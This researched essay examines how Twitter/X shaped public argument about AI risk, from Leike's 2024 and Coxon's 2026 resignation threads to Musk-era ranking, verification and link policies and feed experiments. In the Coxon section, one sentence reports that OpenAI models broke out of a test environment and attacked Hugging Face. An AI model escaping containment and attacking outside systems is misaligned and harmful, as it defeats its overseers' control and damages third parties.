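The directors could have posted their reasons at any time. They told their own employees little more than they told the public, so their silence was a choice about what to disclose and had little to do with the platform. That choice hurt them. If Toner had given her examples on the first day instead of six months later, some staff might have hesitated before signing, although Microsoft and the investors would still have wanted Altman back. X had much more influence on what people thought the dispute was about. The story that doomers were trying to stop progress spread on the first evening, while the more ordinary story of a board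 that didn't trust its chief executive took months to come out.

### Jan Leike's thread, May 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 with a friendly post saying he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. The team was supposed to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike explained his resignation in a thread on 17 May that criticised the company.

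He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities and had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he said. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by telling his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

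The claim about computing power was the easiest to check. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* concluded that OpenAI had apparently broken this promise. Leike did not quite say so in the thread, but people familiar with the team soon told reporters that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI had said it would spread the computing power over four years, which left it some room to argue that it was not yet late, but hardly any once it had closed the team.

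Altman replied on X that he was sad to see Leike go and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer answer on behalf of himself and Altman. He thanked Leike, listed what OpenAI had done to raise awareness of the risks and release its models safely, and said that nobody had a proven method for the path ahead. He responded politely to the general complaint about safety but did not address the complaint about the 20%, the only specific one that included a number.

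A second dispute, over exit agreements, did more damage. The news site Vox reported that departing employees had to agree never to criticise OpenAI or lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, had given up his equity so that he could speak. Altman posted on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the clause should not have been in any document and said he was embarrassed that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. This made his ignorance harder to believe, though he may have signed them without reading them. On 24 May Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, wrote in a thread that he had signed the agreement only to keep his equity, and that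 its terms had forbidden him even to mention it.

OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from it, the clearest policy change to come out of the episode. Vox's documents were the main reason, but Leike's thread helped by making people wonder why so few others had spoken. On 28 May, OpenAI set up a board safety committee that included Altman, but it did not restore the Superalignment team. Leike announced the same day that he was joining Anthropic.

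No law followed directly from Leike's thread. California's SB 53 later protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but the thread was at most one influence among many, and Wiener had also put whistleblower protections in his earlier bill.

### Jacob Coxon's thread, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. In the first of seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

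Coxon argued more carefully in the rest of the thread. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. Comparing his two employers, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to develop the technology first. He thought that a private company should not be taking this gamble. He was hopeful that American labs would agree to slow down, partly because OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

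X had counted over 100 million views of the accusation by 10 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, mistakenly reported these as 100 million people. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several. The count passed 150 million later that day, according to Forlini (2026). At about the same time, a screenshot in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) showed 24.1 million views for the post about dying by the end of the decade, about a sixth as many.

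Leike was far more senior than Coxon, and his best-known post reached 6.1 million views in more than two years. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, got about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg (2026) gives these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and doubts that Coxon stood out because of his argument.

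Coxon's colleagues agreed with him at once. About 80 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, quoted his post, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. His post got over 40 million views. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that his colleagues were simply scared.

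These replies are good evidence of what some people at the labs believe, but much weaker evidence of the danger itself. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate. Hubinger was also talking about a ten-year period, while Coxon was talking about the three or four years left in the decade, and most readers probably merged the two claims.

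The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks these endorsements explain the thread's reach because they turned one man's accusation into something closer to a disclosure. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, emphasizes timing more, because the Hugging Face attack and a run of AI breakthroughs had already made people outside the industry uneasy. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

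Some accounts on X suspected an organised campaign. Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive, which it published 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts quoted him within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked advocacy groups for help that morning. People who resign with a message often do this, and it explains the thread's strong first hour better than its 150 million views.

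### The critics and Amodei's answer

Much of the criticism was about Coxon himself. Users claimed that he had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks, that he was a junior employee, or that he was a Democratic operative. He does seem to have joined Anthropic only that summer, so most of his three years were at OpenAI, which his wording allowed for but did not make clear. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against the personal attacks and thought the thread usefully revealed what people at the labs think. But Marcus rejected the prediction because even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need a way to kill everyone, and he had never seen a convincing account of how it could. He also argued that a decade of such warnings had mostly brought AI companies more investment.

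Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, likewise saw billionaires profiting from panic. The suspicion was natural because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had quit and was calling for limits on the product. Lambert disputed the technical premise. He expects AI to speed up AI research less than the labs expect, because people still have to build the systems and decide how to use scarce computing power, and because models that are superhuman at mathematics remain weak at other kinds of reasoning.

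Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do. Coxon did give advice in his last two posts, but it was for labs, governments and researchers. An ordinary reader frightened by the thread would have found nothing to act on.

Dario Amodei answered on his own website on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not propose to stop training models. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon had also favoured agreements to slow down and had raised a ban only as something that might prove necessary, so paddo overstated the gap in saying that Amodei agreed with the diagnosis but offered the opposite prescription. They differed more over who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies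 running the race at all, while Amodei set out how his company would run it more carefully.

The thread probably did not cause the essay. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared and certainly gave it a larger audience. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the man winning it should set its speed. Toner and McCauley had argued similarly after their time on OpenAI's board that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

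Politicians reacted faster to Coxon than they had to Leike. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had been working on it before Coxon posted. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

In November Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation and voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, under which companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and provide for pacing the most advanced models. The principles were still proposals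 in early December, and no law pausing AI development had followed the thread.

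## What changed under Elon Musk's ownership

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Andreessen, who later put "e/acc" in his profile, had offered $250 million towards the deal, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026). Most of the changes that followed were attempts to raise money or keep people on the site. Musk made few of them with the AI debate in mind, but they still affected it.

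### Paid check marks

A blue check mark used to mean that Twitter's staff had confirmed who owned an account. On 5 November 2022 Twitter began selling the mark for $8 a month. Impostors bought it and posed as Nintendo, the drug company Eli Lilly and Musk's own companies, so Twitter suspended sales within days. It resumed sales on 12 December and disbanded its Trust and Safety Council a few hours later (Michigan Public, 2022). In April 2023 it began removing the old marks from about 300,000 accounts whose owners had not paid. *Twitter begins the blue-check apocalypse as it does away with verification* (Ortutay, 2023) reports that Twitter did not check the identity of individual buyers.

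Musk called the old verification marks a "corrupt" status symbol. He had a point, since Twitter had given them to little-known journalists and not to anonymous engineers who might know far more about AI. Under the new system, a pseudonymous account could display the same mark as a Turing Award winner, which suited a movement like e/acc.

Subscribers also got an advantage in the For You feed, the one that Twitter's ranking software fills. In March 2023 Musk announced that this feed would soon recommend only verified accounts, because nothing else could stop swarms of AI bots from taking over (Fortune (2023)). He then added that users would still see accounts they followed. At the end of that month Twitter published much of its ranking code, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each tweet, the software estimated the probability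 that a user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, and then combined the estimates:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one reaction and each w is the weight Twitter gave that reaction. In the weights Twitter published that spring, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A tweet's score fell sharply if the user was likely to ask to see less of such material. The code then multiplied the scores of subscribers' tweets by between two and four. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times as many readers, because a tweet's reach also depends on how people react to it, and only Twitter had the data to measure the effect.

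Both sides of the AI debate could buy this advantage. It mostly hurt people who refused to pay Musk on principle. AI ethics researchers were probably more likely than most to refuse, because they distrust powerful technology owners.

### Links, research data and payments

Arguments about AI risk tend to be long, and many people who make them use X to direct readers to longer pieces. Mowshowitz and Marcus both publish on the newsletter platform Substack. In April 2023 Substack announced Notes, a service much like Twitter, and within two days Twitter was blocking likes, retweets and comments on tweets that linked to Substack newsletters, as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk answered that Twitter had never blocked the links and that Substack had been trying to download a massive portion of Twitter's data (*Twitter Restricts Substack Links* (2023)). The first claim was true only in that people could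 still post the links. Twitter lifted the restrictions within days.

Links in general got less attention for much longer. Musk said in October 2023 that the ranking software optimises for time spent on X, so links "don't get as much attention", and advised people to post long texts on X instead (Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023)). A year later the essayist and investor Paul Graham complained that he visited X to find out what was going on and could not do that without links. Musk told him to describe the article in the main post and put the link in a reply, saying this "just stops lazy linking" (The Washington Times, 2024).

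In October 2025, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, denied that X deliberately penalized posts with links. He said that people who open a link forget to like or reply to the post, so the software gets no sign that they valued it. *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) sets out his explanation. The marketing news site PPC Land found that ranking code X released in January 2026 predicted 19 kinds of engagement but not whether a reader would click a link, which is consistent with Bier's account. PPC Land later reported that X ended the penalty in late July 2026.

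Whether the cause was a rule or a side effect, an author with a careful 5,000-word argument had good reason to post the conclusion on X and put the reasoning behind an extra click. Subscribers could write posts far longer than 280 characters, though, and Brockman answered Leike with one in 2024.

Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API, an interface that academics' programs had used to download tweets. Narayanan wrote that spring that the company had "essentially shut down" even the modest research the API had allowed, and had fired the team that studied its own algorithms. Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press reported that the European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first such decision under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to the paid check mark and to X's treatment of researchers. X's terms barred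 researchers from collecting public posts automatically, and its fees were high enough to be "dissuasive", according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

The loss of data is a serious obstacle to studying the AI debate. The half-million AI ethics tweets that Wei and colleagues collected end in 2022, just as the debate was becoming important. Much of the evidence for later years comes from screenshots, view counts and participants' memories.

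X began sharing advertising revenue with popular subscribers in July 2023. Payments were at first based on advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument could earn more than one that readers agreed with but didn't reply to. TechRound connects the payments to X's treatment of links, since both encouraged people to keep their work on the platform. The money is unlikely to have mattered to an OpenAI researcher with valuable equity, but it may have mattered to full-time commentators and meme accounts. Their earnings from posts about AI are not public.

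### Musk's own stake in the argument

Musk has taken extinction risk seriously for longer than most people who argue about it on X. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and in March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. He also signed the pause letter in the same month he incorporated xAI. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. Coxon later attributed much the same reasoning to people at Anthropic.

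The timing of Musk's signature fits the suspicion that he wanted to catch up with OpenAI, but his support for SB 1047 is harder to explain that way, because the bill would have covered xAI's largest models too. He may well have sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and also wanted to be the one to handle it.

Musk had more reach than any other participant in the debate. In February 2023, after some of his tweets about the Super Bowl got fewer views than President Biden's, he reportedly told Twitter's engineers to boost his tweets. They changed the software to put his tweets at the top of users' feeds. In late October 2024, Fortune (2024) set up 12 new accounts with invented interests, including fashion, business and sports. Its reporters scrolled through 60 to 100 posts per account on each of five days, and Musk appeared in the first three posts in two-thirds of the sessions. He was campaigning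 for Trump at the time, and the software has little information about the interests of new users, so an AI researcher's feed may have looked quite different.

In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt. Musk said the deal would combine the two companies' data and models, among other things (Fortune (2025)). SpaceX, his rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and renamed itself SpaceXAI in July (Hutchinson (2026), *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*). Musk controls the shareholder vote there too, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

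Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore now argue about their employers on a site that belongs to a competitor, and their posts can help improve its models. Musk used his own account against OpenAI during its November 2023 crisis, when he shared an anonymous letter accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit, and he sued the company the following year. Nobody has shown that X promoted Leike's and Coxon's threads, which attacked two of Musk's competitors, and Leike's thread got far fewer views than one would expect if Musk had wanted everyone to see it. But outsiders would struggle to detect a small boost without the data that X stopped giving them.

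### Two experiments on the feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of Twitter's ranking software by comparing it with a chronological feed. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, with funding from a Berkeley centre for AI safety research. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the software would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the participants about every tweet.

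The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the usual spread between tweets. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). So the software predicted what people would react to better than it predicted which political tweets they wanted to read.

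Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets people said they valued. Its tweets were less angry and less hostile, but much of the drop in hostility came from leaving out the other side's tweets, and it isn't clear that this would improve a debate.

These results describe single tweets on one occasion. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to use either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% used For You, the default. Because participants started on different feeds, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

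Switching from the Following feed to For You moved people's political views to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, those who switched ended 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on Following (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

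Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because For You had already changed whom people followed. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their Following feeds too. By the end, posts from conservative accounts made up a 9-percentage-point larger share of what their Following feeds would have shown them. Longtime For You users had presumably followed such accounts before the experiment, and switching feeds did not unfollow them. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to new material. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and off, but differences in personality could still explain it.

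Neither experiment measured posts about AI. The finding about anger probably applies best to the AI debate, because AI Twitter also has hostile camps and the ranking formula did not treat any subject differently. The effect on whom people follow may matter even more, because someone who follows an e/acc or AI safety account after For You recommends it will keep seeing its posts in either feed. For You also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists, so its users may have learned about AI more from activists than from reporters. The conservative shift is a poor guide to the AI debate, since both the accelerationist and safety camps include people on the left and the right.

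The experiments also can't show what Musk changed, because both took place after he bought Twitter and compared two feeds from his tenure. A study published in 2022, before the purchase, found that Twitter's software amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, cites it in his comments on the newer experiment.

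### Who left and who stayed

Many academics tried to leave within weeks of the purchase, usually first for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose users can follow one another. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) tracked 7,542 scholars who had put their names on public lists of academics on Mastodon. Of these, 7,505 posted there in November 2022. By October 2023 the number had fallen to 2,398.

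Wang and colleagues could match 3,131 of these scholars to Twitter accounts, and about 80% of those were still posting on Twitter after the year ended. People with large Twitter followings were more likely to give up on Mastodon, probably because they had the most to lose. Information security researchers, who had gathered on their own server, were more likely than most to stay, and about 41% of them remained for nearly the whole year. Some AI researchers also started a server, sigmoid.social, but the big labs kept announcing their models on Twitter.

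Bluesky, which looks and works much like the old Twitter, attracted more scientists. For their 2025 paper *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*, Shiffman and Wester surveyed 813 scientists, science educators and communicators. About 40% had deleted their Twitter accounts, and only 11% still used Twitter actively. Three-quarters of those who had used it for networking now found it much less useful for that. The paper's title is too broad, though, because only people who already used Bluesky could take part, which excluded machine-learning researchers who had stayed on X and ignored Bluesky. The survey explains why people moved, but it can't be used to estimate how many did.

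Many of the scientists made Bluesky their main platform in November 2024, after Trump's election. Some AI researchers also tried it that month. On 26 November Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, released a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. Hundreds of people replied angrily, many accusing him of theft, and some sent death threats. He withdrew the dataset within hours and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent". Trolls then published larger datasets, including one of almost 300 million posts, as 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes.

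The critics had a reasonable complaint, because van Strien's dataset recorded who had written each post, while researchers who had earlier used 235 million Bluesky posts had anonymised them. But users soon turned their anger on people who had nothing to do with the dataset. They put Hugging Face staff on blocklists of AI accounts, which let thousands of strangers block them at once. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, by an AI practitioner who was put on such a list, found artists and writers among the critics, some with "No AI" in their profiles. It also quotes AI people who decided to stay off Bluesky, including one who had expected it to become "the next data twitter".

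Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher who had criticised the pause letter and also worked at Hugging Face, thanked Bluesky's users for raising the issue of consent. Her response suggests how people were dividing between platforms. Bluesky was fairly comfortable for critics of the AI industry but unpleasant for people who worked in it, and Gebru's research institute had already set up its own Mastodon server. These moves probably left the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up arguing mostly with each other on X. A handful of cases can't show how many people moved, and some of Mitchell's and Gebru's colleagues stayed on X.

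### Musk or ChatGPT

By January 2026, Meta's Threads had overtaken X in daily mobile users, with 141.5 million to X's 125 million. Yet in September, Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* described X as the place where people who make AI news explain it, debate it and sometimes break it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opened an account in July. Mark Zuckerberg was posting on X again despite owning Threads, and researchers at Chinese labs used X to reach readers abroad.

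AI Twitter existed before Musk bought the platform, and Axios notes that ChatGPT came out about a month after the purchase. Because the two events were so close together, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects on the debate.

ChatGPT was probably the main cause of the debate's growth. It gave investors, politicians and ordinary users a reason to care about an argument that had previously interested a few thousand people. The debate grew in newspapers and legislatures as well as on Twitter, and even the pause letter was signed on a separate website rather than on Twitter. Musk did not make the argument hostile either. Jezos and his friends launched e/acc five months before the purchase, and users piled on Galactica while sales of the new check mark were suspended, using the same reply and quote buttons they had had for years.

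However, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 does not explain why people like Mitchell and Gebru dropped out, since it gave them more reason than ever to argue about language models. Twitter would probably have kept more of them under its old owners. Musk's treatment of links and subscribers must also have changed which posts people saw, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. Most AI researchers stayed because their readers and rivals were still on X, the same reason scholars came back from Mastodon.
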